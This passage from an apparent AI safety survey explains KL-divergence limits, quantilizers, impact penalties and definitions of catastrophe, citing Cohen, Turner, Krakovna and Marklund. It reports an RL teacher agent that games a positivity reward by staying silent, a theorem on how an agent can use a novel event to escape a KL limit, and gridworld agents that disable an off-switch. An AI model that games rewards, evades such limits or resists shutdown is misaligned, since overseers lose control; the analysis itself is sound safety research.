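A related rule limits how far an agent's policy may move from a trusted one. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

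KL(P‖T) = sum over all actions a of P(a) × log(P(a) / T(a))

Here P(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, and T(a) is the trusted policy's. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are the same, and grows when the agent often does things that the trusted policy rarely does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the agent always takes an action that the trusted policy takes about once in 22,000 times, the divergence is 10 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 4.6 nats from its source.

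Developers of language models use this rule widely. They train a base model to predict text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) calls this the most prevalent method of its kind in practice, while *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) lists the penalty as optional.

An action that is impossible under the trusted policy stays impossible, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. For actions that are rare, the rule protects much less than a quantilizer does. If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in ten million choices, an agent within 1 nat of it can cause one almost 8% of the time. KL divergence is an average, so the agent can stay within the limit by behaving normally in most cases while making the disaster far more likely. A quantilizer prevents this by limiting the probability of each action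 separately.

Some other measures of closeness are worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. With a limit of 0.01 on this distance, an agent could cause a disaster 1% of the time even if the trusted policy never would.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

Designers don't have a formula for how a trusted person behaves, so they use a model trained on examples of that behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how this can make the rule fail. The model learns to assign reasonable probabilities to what people do, but it may also assign more than tiny probabilities to things they never do.

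Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the imitation presses it 1% of the time. The imitation's error in predicting that person is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitation that considers every program that might be producing the person's actions. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and the imitation updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Each program has a counterpart that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues nearly the maximum reward. The counterpart needs a fixed number of extra bits, Δ, to specify the reward and the level to aim for, recognise the event, and search for a plan.

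The second program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so data from before the event doesn't change this ratio. When the event happens, the imitation assigns a probability of at least 2^−Δ to the person now pursuing nearly maximal reward. An agent that does so is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, from the imitation over the rest of its life. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses a similar copy to make a pessimistic agent avoid new events, but here the copy lets an agent use a new event to escape the limit.

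If Δ were 100 bits, for example, the agent could switch to near-maximal reward using 69 nats. Spread over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action, so a limit that looks strict for each action would still permit the switch. This holds even if the person being imitated would never behave that way.

More training data barely helps. It can cover some simple events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that don't appear even in enormous datasets.

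The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can fall within the limit, but not that training would find it. It also assumes an imitator that no computer can run exactly. Its practical importance depends on whether real models, like this imitator, tend not to rule out simple behaviour in new situations.

### A teacher that stops talking

To test this, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the base model for the KL limit. A second program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

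The researchers first tried the usual method, a constant KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never made progress. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing. If the student is silent too, each of its empty replies counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the agent can collect many of these rewards before the conversation ends. The first few silences used most of the KL budget. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single spacing, which fitted in more rewards.

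OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations. It chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent 82% of the time, so the larger budget produced a worse teacher. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agents were silent even more often, although their divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit total divergence rather than divergence per token.

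An agent within 10 nats of the base model can reliably do anything the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If so, the agent was further from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was already a simple behaviour, whereas the behaviour in the proof is simple because it maximises reward. The result was also not catastrophic. The experiment used one task and six agents, three with a 20-nat budget and three with a 10-nat budget. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned to earn much less reward.

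### Replacing "wouldn't" with "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but using a pessimistic imitation as the base. This imitation keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the person replies and a 10% chance that they stay silent, while another gives 99% and 1%. The pessimistic imitation replies with 90% probability, stays silent with 1%, and asks the person for help with the remaining 9%.

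If one of the plausible models is correct, the pessimistic imitation never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitation is therefore also within that limit of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The set has to be large enough to keep the correct model in it with high probability, but a larger set leads to more requests for help. In theory these requests become rare, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. But nobody knows how to approximate this imitation efficiently, so the researchers couldn't test it. They also expect that keeping a superhuman agent close to human behaviour would limit what it could achieve.

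### How much a safe goal has to specify

The methods so far assume that unrestrained pursuit of the stated goal is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove that it is under certain conditions, for goals that score only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. They define catastrophic performance by comparing two kinds of ignorance:

- **Contemporary value, V₀.** This is the best expected value of a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or people's preferences. It represents useless but harmless behaviour, such as the fallen robot's.
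- **Primordial value, V̄.** Here a very capable agent knows the environment but maximises a goal that contains no information about people's preferences. V̄ is the best expected value that any such goal yields.

Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold V†. Designers may set V† anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case. If V₀ is 0.6, V̄ is 0 and σ̄ is 0.02, the threshold can be anything from 0.01 to 0.6. At the top of that range, an agent only slightly worse than a useless one counts as catastrophic. Because the definition uses expected value, an agent that usually does excellent work but occasionally ruins everything could still meet the threshold.

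Their theorem is the bound I ≥ D/p, where I is the information about people's preferences that a safe goal must contain, which may be millions of bits, and p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome. A simplified case shows why D is divided by p. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups and only one group, unknown to the designers, will turn out to be attainable, so p is one in a million. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that scores highest on its goal. The designers therefore have to make the top-scoring outcome safe in most of the groups. If each group takes D bits, the total is about a million times D, which is D/p.

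The full theorem assumes that the outcomes' true values are unrelated, that the designers fix the goal before the agent learns what it can do, and that people's preferences contain no information about what is attainable.

The assumption of unrelated values is the least realistic, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike another. One version of the theorem groups similar outcomes and gives every outcome in a group the same value. In that version, p is the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

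That argument fails for some broad groups, such as all outcomes in which the agent did nothing. Every environment allows exactly one detailed version of that outcome. If people value all these versions about equally, p is close to 1, and the bound falls from millions of bits to a few. A goal that rewards only inaction is indeed easy to specify. The theorem is more convincing for useful goals, where the good outcomes differ in detail and no single kind is always achievable.

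### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues' other main result concerns agents that optimise less. They start from P₀, which gives equal probability to all the policies that look best to someone with no information, and call the optimisation pressure a number that can be written here as s. The agent chooses probabilities P for its policies to maximise

s × (expected score on the stated goal) − KL(P‖P₀)

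The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(s × score) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. When s is 0 the agent keeps P₀, and as s grows it settles on the policies with the highest scores.

Goldilocks' Law is their result that even a goal with very little information about people's preferences can beat V₀ on average, at some positive value of s. For a finite number of policies and outcomes, the proof uses a goal made of a small multiple of people's true preferences plus random noise. As s rises from 0, the noise cancels out on average, and the expected true value rises at a rate equal to the multiple times the variance in the policies' true values. This rate is positive if there is some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in true value, so a small enough amount of pressure raises the expected true value.

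The law proves that a good level of optimisation pressure exists, but it doesn't show how to find that level, how wide the good range is or how large the gain is. The proof also uses a goal that the theorists constructed, so designers who already have a flawed goal can't assume that some level of pressure will do better than none.

An invented example shows why the setting is hard to find. Suppose there are 10,000 policies that look alike at the start. Of these, 9,000 are ordinary, with a score and a true value of 0.5, and 999 are good, with a score and a true value of 0.8. One is disastrous, with a score of 1 and a true value of 0.

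| Pressure s | Average stated score | Average true value | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.5% |
| 17 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 75% |

The true value is highest when s is about 17, but designers who can see only the stated score have no reason to stop there, because that score keeps rising. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found a similar curve in language models. As optimisation for a flawed reward moved a model away from its base policy, its score on the intended reward rose and then fell.

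Developers already limit how hard models optimise by keeping them close to their base policy or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits how valuable the system can be, and suggest letting the agent keep learning people's preferences while it works. Their theorem doesn't cover an agent whose goal changes in this way.

The pressure that is best on average may also be unsafe. In the example, the chance of disaster at s = 17 is about 280 times the chance with no pressure. Even so, the chance of seeing no disaster in 20 trial runs at that setting is more than 50%.

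## Whether human values enter these methods after all

Each family of methods leaves its designers with choices like the rating of a household fuse, which someone chose knowing that people dislike house fires. If designers who wanted something else would have to choose differently to be safe, the choice contains information about what people want, even if the formula never mentions it.

For impact penalties, David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans went through these choices in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Most proposals fit one formula:

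score = R(s) − λ × d(s, b)

R is the stated reward, s is the present state, b is the baseline, and d measures how far s deviates from b. The designers choose the weight λ, the baseline b, and the measure d. They also choose the terms in which the agent describes the world and, if d depends on abilities, the auxiliary goals.

### Which baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld modelled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a hungry customer eats a dish when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent has to reach a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. With this baseline it takes the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore a dish once the customer has eaten it. An agent with no penalty leaves the dish alone. Using the starting state amounts to assuming that things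 should stay as they were when the agent was switched on. Turner has also pointed out that if a method compares abilities with those at the start, letting people shut the agent down would count as a large change, because the agent was running then.

A second baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer now gets the sushi, but the agent has a reason to put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) suggests keeping this baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also make it ignore harm that follows from the work. The agent would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since shutdown would end the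 reward. The baseline has another problem if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, because doing nothing from the start then means a crash.

Turner's baseline, a single step of doing nothing, removes the reason to put the vase back, because the agent is penalized for each action only once. Vika describes how this can lead an agent to kill a pedestrian. The agent is driving along a straight road, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Someone ahead is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, it forecasts what would happen if it then did nothing, and it is penalized for the death it foresees, whether or not it later brakes. By the next step, doing nothing already means hitting the pedestrian, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one. For the same reason, an agent sent to the shops leaves the front door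 open behind it.

An agent can undo its own effects by closing the door or by putting the vase back. People want it to close the door but not to put the vase back, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task and opening the door was only a means to it. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to find the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent would leave those consequences alone and could undo everything else. This needs no list of values, but some consequences of success are unwelcome. If a robot delivers a parcel that blocks a fire exit, the rule would stop the robot from clearing the exit, because the blockage is a consequence of the delivery.

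In the comments on the post, Adam Shimi asked whether a baseline should sometimes represent what ought to happen. Krakovna answered that it represents what happens by default, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. If someone dies while the agent is doing nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This is a moral position about responsibility, though one many people would agree with. Someone who thinks that letting a person die is as bad as killing them would need a different baseline.

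### Which changes are large

Lindner and colleagues illustrate how the measure of deviation can go wrong with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 100 kilograms of oxygen per tonne of product, and another, equally fast, releases 10 kilograms of poison. The system chooses the reaction that releases poison whenever λ is above zero but small enough to keep the plant running. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

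Mass is a crude measure, and Krakovna and colleagues put the better ones into a general form:

D = sum over all x of wₓ × f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a source of value, such as an auxiliary goal or a state the agent might want to reach. Vₓ(s) is how much of that value the agent can obtain from state s, and wₓ is its weight. The function f determines whether gains count as well as losses. Designers could make the formula account for oxygen and poison by giving "the air is breathable" a large weight. But to do this for everything that matters, they would have to approximate what people want in every state, which is the problem they hoped to avoid.

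In a comment on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong argued that a penalty needs to represent what things are, because a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon startled into flight is not. Krakovna replied that a measure based on options already separates these cases, since killing the pedestrian removes more options. Koen Holtman then asked about a vehicle that must run over one human, several pigeons or several cats. He doubted that adjusting constants in a formula about lost options could reproduce people's particular views about how those lives compare. Krakovna agreed that impact measures are unlikely to work without any such information. Her first reply still partly holds, because it covers the contrast that matters most, but it fails for harms that remove few options or the same number of them.

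Random auxiliary goals are less neutral than they look, because they protect only things that affect what the agent can achieve. In Turner's example, breaking a vase on the other side of the planet doesn't affect this, so the penalty is zero. A designer who cares about distant vases has to add a goal that depends on them.

### How the agent describes the world

Even harmless actions change later weather, as Filan pointed out. A powerful agent that can predict those changes will predict that every action takes the world far from the baseline. With a large λ it does nothing, and with a small λ the penalty cannot distinguish a different pattern of clouds from a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues note that this problem gets worse as the agent predicts better. A coarser description of the world helps somewhat, for example tracking groups of customers instead of each person when forecasting online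 sales. But hurricanes and sunny days differ in coarse descriptions too, and an advanced agent may revise its own description to predict better.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of particular futures, and this part of the problem may not require human values. Walking across a room changes which storms occur, but it hardly changes the chance of a storm in any given week, because countless other disturbances also affect the weather. An agent that set out to create a hurricane would change that chance a great deal. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this method in 2021, and even a perfect version would give the same score to steering a hurricane into a city and steering it away.

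### Mentors, rewards and world-models

A pessimistic agent depends on a mentor who never causes the catastrophe. Vanessa Kosoy explicitly makes a similar assumption in her theory of agents that can hand decisions to a human. According to *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she assumes that the human avoids traps and at least sometimes takes the best action. A trap is a state from which the agent can never again come close to the best possible score per step. The agent takes only actions that it is fairly confident the human could take in the same situation.

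What counts as a trap depends on the score, and a mentor's values and understanding affect which harms the mentor avoids. An accountant who would never bankrupt the firm may approve a contract that ruins a river. With an ecologist as mentor instead, the same agent at the same β protects different things. The theory also requires the human and the agent to have the same actions available. This is simple when both type on a keyboard, but a kitchen robot's arm moves differently from a human's, so someone would have to decide which of its movements correspond to a cook's actions.

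Human values enter less through the rewards, because Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem does not require rewards to express what people want. But rewards still affect what the agent does with familiar actions. For example, if a doctor acting as mentor occasionally prescribes an antibiotic and the agent earns reward for quick recoveries, the agent may prescribe it to everyone, unless β is high enough to exclude the resulting drug resistance as an event in its own right.

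The set of world-models is the most neutral of these choices, since it can include every world that a program could simulate within given limits. Some bias remains because the theorem protects more easily against events that a short program can recognise, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short term for "person", harm to people is a simpler event, so the agent excludes it at a lower β.

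### The trusted source

Using a quantilizer still requires someone to judge that the ordinary conduct of its source is acceptable. Taylor's bound holds for every possible measure of harm, so it doesn't require specifying human values, but it limits harm only to a multiple of what the source already does. If the clerks at a bank regularly approve loans that ruin the borrowers, a quantilizer built on those clerks may do so up to 1/q times as often as they do.

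Sources are safe for different reasons. Random typing seldom causes a disaster because it seldom achieves anything, whereas a skilled engineer could cause one but chooses not to. Only the engineer is much use as a source, and the engineer's restraint comes from values. If a predictive model replaces the engineer, those values shape the agent's behavior only to the extent that the recorded examples reveal them. Cohen and colleagues showed that in unfamiliar situations the examples may not reveal enough.

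Mentors and trusted sources bring human values into these methods through what they do rather than by describing them. The methods are still strictly value-agnostic, since their definitions don't state what people want, but their safety depends on what particular people want.

### Stand-ins for "bad"

A method that has no description of values needs some other property to represent "bad". For each candidate property, the table gives one catastrophe it misses and one benefit it blocks.

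| Stand-in | Catastrophe it misses | Benefit it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | A drug leaves millions in severe pain but able to do everything they did before | Eradicating a virus |
| Unprecedented | A river slowly dies from waste that the mentor has always discharged | A cure that no mentor could have found |
| Power-gaining | A plant leaks a gas that kills a city | Building enough vaccine factories to end a pandemic |
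| Worse than a reference value | A disaster happens that the agent could have prevented, but that would have happened without it | A treatment that works, although the user expects it to do harm |

Turner accepts that no stand-in can cover every conceivable set of values. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* gives the example of an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, so tying a shoe is a catastrophe for that agent. Turner sets such cases aside as specific to certain values and concentrates on events that ruin almost everyone's prospects. This works for the shoe example, but the painful drug is harder to set aside, because nearly everyone would call it a catastrophe even though it leaves people's abilities intact.

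A pessimistic agent waits for its mentor to try something new first, so if no human researcher could find the cure, more patience or data will not help the agent find it.

Designers could combine the stand-ins of irreversibility, novelty and gaining power. An agent that avoids actions with any of these properties will miss fewer catastrophes but block more benefits, while an agent that avoids only actions with all three will do the opposite. Neither combination can distinguish a good event from a bad one if they are alike in every respect the method measures. For example, one new drug might permanently end a chronic pain and another might permanently cause one. Both effects are irreversible and unprecedented, and neither gives the agent power. If the pain does not stop people from doing things, their abilities are also the same in both cases. The agent might withhold the second drug because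 it expects people to object and switch the agent off, but then their values are preventing the harm.

### A definition with two reference values

The last stand-in avoids this problem by using people's preferences openly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, gave it a precise form. An agent's expected value V, measured by its designer's true preferences, is η-catastrophic if

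V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅

The baseline value, V∅, is the value people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the value of a course of events unrelated to what they want. The number η expresses the degree of catastrophe, from 0 to 1. A robot that breaks a vase brings the value below V∅, but only far enough to count as a catastrophe at a tiny η. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

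Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a 48-by-48 gridworld. The reward is highest near one square and lowest near another. People have already brought the world close to the best square, and at each step they have an 80% chance of bringing it one step closer. With a discount factor of 0.9, V∅ is about 7.8, with 4.1 from what people have already achieved and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. V⊥ is 0. An agent with an expected value of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

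Formally, V⊥ is the value of the course of events that the shortest possible program generates without any information about people's preferences. Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks, illustrates why this should be terrible. In a world of a billion cells and 440 kinds of block, a program of 12 symbols can give every arrangement the same probability. Such a world almost never contains the city a player has spent years building, or what the player most detests, such as a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. V⊥ is therefore far above the worst possible value, which suits an agent that is indifferent to people rather than malicious. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no program of 12 symbols or fewer could do much better. In earlier work they used the results of a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal, but they dropped this because it relied on non-obvious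 facts about the environment.

Impact measures also use baselines, but they have the agent calculate its distance from the baseline and try to keep that distance small. Under this definition, the theorist compares values to judge the agent, and the agent need not calculate anything. The definition rates a plant that releases oxygen far above one that releases poison, whatever the mass of the waste, so it cannot serve as a value-agnostic safeguard, but researchers can test one against it.

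The definition is limited as a test because it uses an average, like the threshold in Marklund and colleagues' earlier work, so large gains can hide rare catastrophes. It is also meaningful only if V∅ is higher than V⊥. Marklund and colleagues consider the exceptions contrived, but people who think extreme suffering is worse than nothing might disagree in the case of a long war or famine.

Philosophers face a similar choice when they define existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should depend on what actually happens or on what one could expect beforehand, and if the latter, whether it should count lost expected value or lost potential. Marklund and colleagues count expected value, while Turner's concern with what people can still achieve is closer to potential. The two measures differ on the painful drug, which reduces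 expected value but barely affects potential, and on the loss of a wonderful future that was never likely, which reduces potential but barely affects expected value.

### Kosoy's reference value

Marklund and colleagues mention a baseline closely related to V∅ that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to its user. Her "Hippocratic principle" requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. This baseline avoids the highway crash, because a car that delegates has a human driver.

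Kosoy's formula also limits how far gains can offset losses. It counts only the AI's shortfall in each of many possible worlds and requires the average shortfall to be very small. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the AI does better than the user by 20 in one and worse by 5 in the other. Its average result is better by 7.5, but its average shortfall is 2.5, so it fails the test. Within each world, however, the formula still uses an expected value, so a small chance of ruin there can have little effect on the result.

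An agent could pass by delegating every decision, so Kosoy outlined a way to do better. The user regularly reports how likely she thinks she is to succeed, and how soon. For a short period, the agent chooses among actions she might plausibly take, favouring those after which she would report better prospects. Some actions could improve her reports by clouding her judgement, such as getting her drunk. The agent therefore quantilizes, which limits how much more often it takes such actions than she would. Kosoy later revised the details. The method doesn't need a general theory of the user's values, but it does need her to judge her prospects clearly and report them honestly.

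### Fewer assumptions instead of none

In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna's criterion is that designing an impact measure should be easier than learning human values in general. This asks for fewer value assumptions instead of none. Turner's main reason for wanting none was that a safeguard should not fail along with the system it guards. By that reasoning, the weaker requirement is sound if the remaining information about values comes from a source that can be right when the agent's goal is wrong. The number of assumptions is a poor guide to this. A learned score for "bad change" is a single assumption, but it is likely to fail whenever value learning fails. Relying on a mentor requires several assumptions, yet an AI that has badly misunderstood its goal can still have a sensible mentor.

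The present state of the world is one such source. Holtman observed that a rule against straying far from the existing world contains a huge amount of information that nobody has to write down. People have spent centuries arranging their surroundings to suit themselves. Marklund and colleagues add that evolution also fitted people to their surroundings. For example, people need oxygen because they evolved where there was oxygen. An agent that preserves these surroundings respects many human wishes without being told what they are. But the present world is much better evidence of what to keep than of what to change, and people want powerful agents mainly to change things.

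Turner, by contrast, thinks that a clean way to stop an AI from seizing power, if one exists, will not need to represent what things are or how much people care about them. Completely preventing ordinary side effects will need that information, and he considers that goal hopeless for superhuman agents unless someone can first stop them from seizing power. These priorities are reasonable, but some other safeguard would have to handle the gas leak and the painful drug.

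Lindner and colleagues suggest using human values only where the measure needs them. The agent could respond to a high impact score by asking its designer, instead of treating the score as a penalty. Someone at the chemical plant could then approve the oxygen. This could recover many of the benefits that a penalty blocks, though people would have to answer some questions. It does not help with a catastrophe that the measure scores as low-impact, because the agent would have no reason to ask.

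## Whether a penalty can be set between harmful and useless

The designers of an impact measure must choose λ, the weight on the penalty, however they define a large change. The plans available to the agent determine whether any value of λ is both safe and useful.

### When a safe and useful λ exists

Suppose an agent can choose among three plans. Doing nothing earns no reward and has no impact. A reasonable plan earns 5 and has an impact of 1. A catastrophic plan has an impact of 10, but it earns 10 because the stated goal leaves out the damage. The agent picks the plan with the highest reward after subtracting λ times the impact.

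| λ | Doing nothing | Reasonable plan | Catastrophic plan | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 4.7 | 7 | Catastrophic plan |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | −10 | Reasonable plan |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −50 | Doing nothing |

The reasonable plan beats doing nothing when 5 − λ is above 0, so λ must be below 5. It beats the catastrophic plan when 5 − λ is greater than 10 − 10λ, so λ must be above 5/9, or about 0.56. Any value between 0.56 and 5 makes the agent safe and useful. The upper limit is nine times the lower one, so the designers have plenty of room for error.

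Now suppose the measure underrates the catastrophe, giving it an impact of only 2. The agent then prefers the reasonable plan to the catastrophe only when λ is above 5, but still prefers the plan to doing nothing only when λ is below 5, so no λ makes it choose the reasonable plan. As the designers lower λ past 5, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe. Krakovna suspected that Turner's own-goal penalty would produce this kind of jump.

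In general, let the reasonable plan have reward r₁ and impact i₁, and let the catastrophic plan have a higher reward r₂ and a higher impact i₂. The safe and useful values are those for which

(r₂ − r₁) / (i₂ − i₁) < λ < r₁ / i₁

Such values exist only if r₁/i₁ is greater than r₂/i₂, meaning that the reasonable plan must yield more reward per unit of impact than the catastrophe. In the first example, the reasonable plan yields 5 per unit and the catastrophe yields 1. In the second example, both yield 5.

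The ratio of a catastrophe's measured impact to that of ordinary work must therefore exceed the ratio of their rewards. If the catastrophe earns a thousand times as much reward, its measured impact must be more than a thousand times as large. Designers can make this easier by limiting the reward. If the task is finished once the agent has earned 5, the catastrophic plan can't earn more than that, and any λ between 0 and 5 is safe. An impact penalty is therefore better suited to tasks with a natural end, such as "deliver this parcel", than to open-ended ones, such as "make as much money as possible".

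The range also changes from task to task. Suppose the same agent has to build a bridge. The reasonable plan earns 5 and has an impact of 20, and the catastrophic plan earns 10 and has an impact of 100. λ must be between about 0.06 and 0.25, which doesn't overlap with the range for the first task. If the designers set λ to 0.1 for the bridge and leave it there for the first task, the agent will choose the catastrophic plan. This was Shah's worry about the elder-care robot. Designers can address it by setting λ separately for each task, but then they need a safe way to set it every time.

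### Starting strict and relaxing in steps

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2020) proposes starting with a very strict penalty and relaxing it slowly until the agent does something useful enough. Turner divides the impact by a number R, while the AUP formula multiplies it by λ, so R is 1/λ and raising R is the same as lowering λ.

As λ falls, the agent switches to a more ambitious plan only when the extra reward is worth the extra impact. Turner compares this to choosing between odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. The round averages $11.25 an hour, but it pays only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, about $8.33 an hour. Someone who can do either job should take the round only if they value their time at less than $8.33 an hour. Similarly, the catastrophic plan in the first example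 beats doing nothing whenever λ is below 1, but because a reasonable plan is also available, the agent doesn't choose the catastrophe until λ is below 0.56.

Turner proves that four numbers are enough to guarantee a safe range. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designers need the lowest reward they would accept, u₁, and the reward of the best reasonable plan, u₂. They also need an upper limit i on the impact of reasonable plans and a lower limit I on the impact of catastrophes. Then:

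- Every plan that earns less than u₁ loses to the best reasonable plan once λ is below (u₂ − u₁)/i, because that plan earns at least u₂ − u₁ more and has at most i more impact.
- Every catastrophe loses to a reasonable plan while λ is above (1 − u₁)/(I − i), because a catastrophe can earn at most 1 − u₁ more and has at least I − i more impact.

Suppose the designers would accept a reward of 0.4, the best reasonable plan earns 0.7, and every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan. If i is 1, the agent does acceptable work once λ is below 0.3, and no catastrophic plan can score highest until λ is below 0.067. The top of this safe range is 4.5 times the bottom, so the designers can't skip it if each step divides λ by less than 4.5. With these rewards, the theorem guarantees a safe range whenever catastrophes have more than three times the impact of reasonable plans.

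Designers have to estimate how much larger the impact of a catastrophe is than that of ordinary work, but they don't have to list every plan or know how badly the stated goal overrates a catastrophe. Turner accepts that this estimate will be informal, but thinks it is better than assuming that the penalty is "probably severe enough". It is an improvement, because designers then know which quantity to argue about. However, Shah and Filan doubt that a value-agnostic measure can rate every catastrophe far enough above ordinary work, and the guarantee fails if the measure underrates even one.

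Donald Hobson objected in a comment that a plan might have an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No ordinary λ would stop it, so Hobson preferred a fixed limit on impact. Turner replied that rewards in the theorem can't exceed 1, and that there are good theoretical reasons not to use fixed limits, but didn't say what they are. A fixed limit works in some cases where no λ does. If the catastrophe's impact is 2 and the reasonable plan's is 1, a limit of 1.5 excludes only the catastrophe.

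The reply answers Hobson's example but creates another problem. If designers compress an enormous range of rewards into the interval from 0 to 1, ordinary work will earn a reward close to 0. Suppose the lowest acceptable reward is 0.0005 and the best reasonable plan earns 0.001. The theorem then gives a guarantee only if catastrophes have more than 2,000 times the impact of reasonable plans.

The starting value of R matters too. Turner imagines a team that has proved its safe range is wide enough and plans to start with R at 1. That may not be safe, because the right number depends on the units of reward and impact. Turner suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip. The penalty for making a paperclip is then 1, the highest possible reward, so the agent can't gain from any plan with a larger impact. The designers then raise R by the same amount at each step.

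This is safe but can be slow. If the reasonable plans have a million times the impact of a paperclip, the agent in the example might take more than three million steps to start doing acceptable work. Halving λ each time would take 22 steps, and would still not skip a range of values whose top is 4.5 times its bottom.

The gridworld tests in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) give the procedure some support. In the crate level, the agent never finishes when λ is above 1, finishes safely at moderate values, and starts to wedge the crate in the corner at small ones. Turner and colleagues conclude that designers can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent is effective, which makes them less likely to deploy an agent that isn't cautious enough. However, this worked in a small gridworld where the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

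### When the first useful plan is harmful

Lowering the penalty weight λ until the agent does its task can make it harmful, as the off-switch level shows. The agent there can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, and without lookahead, AUP leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1. The first time the agent succeeded, it would therefore have disabled the switch. Lowering λ in smaller steps wouldn't help, because the agent would go straight from useless to harmful.

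Lowering λ gradually can also cause harm even when a good value exists. The first example shows this if we add a fourth plan, a catastrophe with a reward of only 3 and a measured impact of 0.5. The agent does nothing when λ is above 6, chooses the new catastrophe when λ is between 4 and 6, and chooses the reasonable plan when λ is between 0.56 and 4. A λ of 2 would be safe, but designers who start with a high λ and lower it slowly will reach the catastrophe first. The first plan to beat doing nothing is always the one with the most reward per unit of impact, so the procedure is safe only if that plan is harmless.

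Turner's theorem excludes this case by assuming that every catastrophe has a large measured impact. Designers who doubt the assumption could have the agent describe its plan before acting, or test each penalty setting in a simulation. Someone would then have to recognise a bad plan, and the bad plans that the penalty fails to block are those with a small measured impact. An engineer who sees no danger in forty commands that would disable a power grid would approve them.

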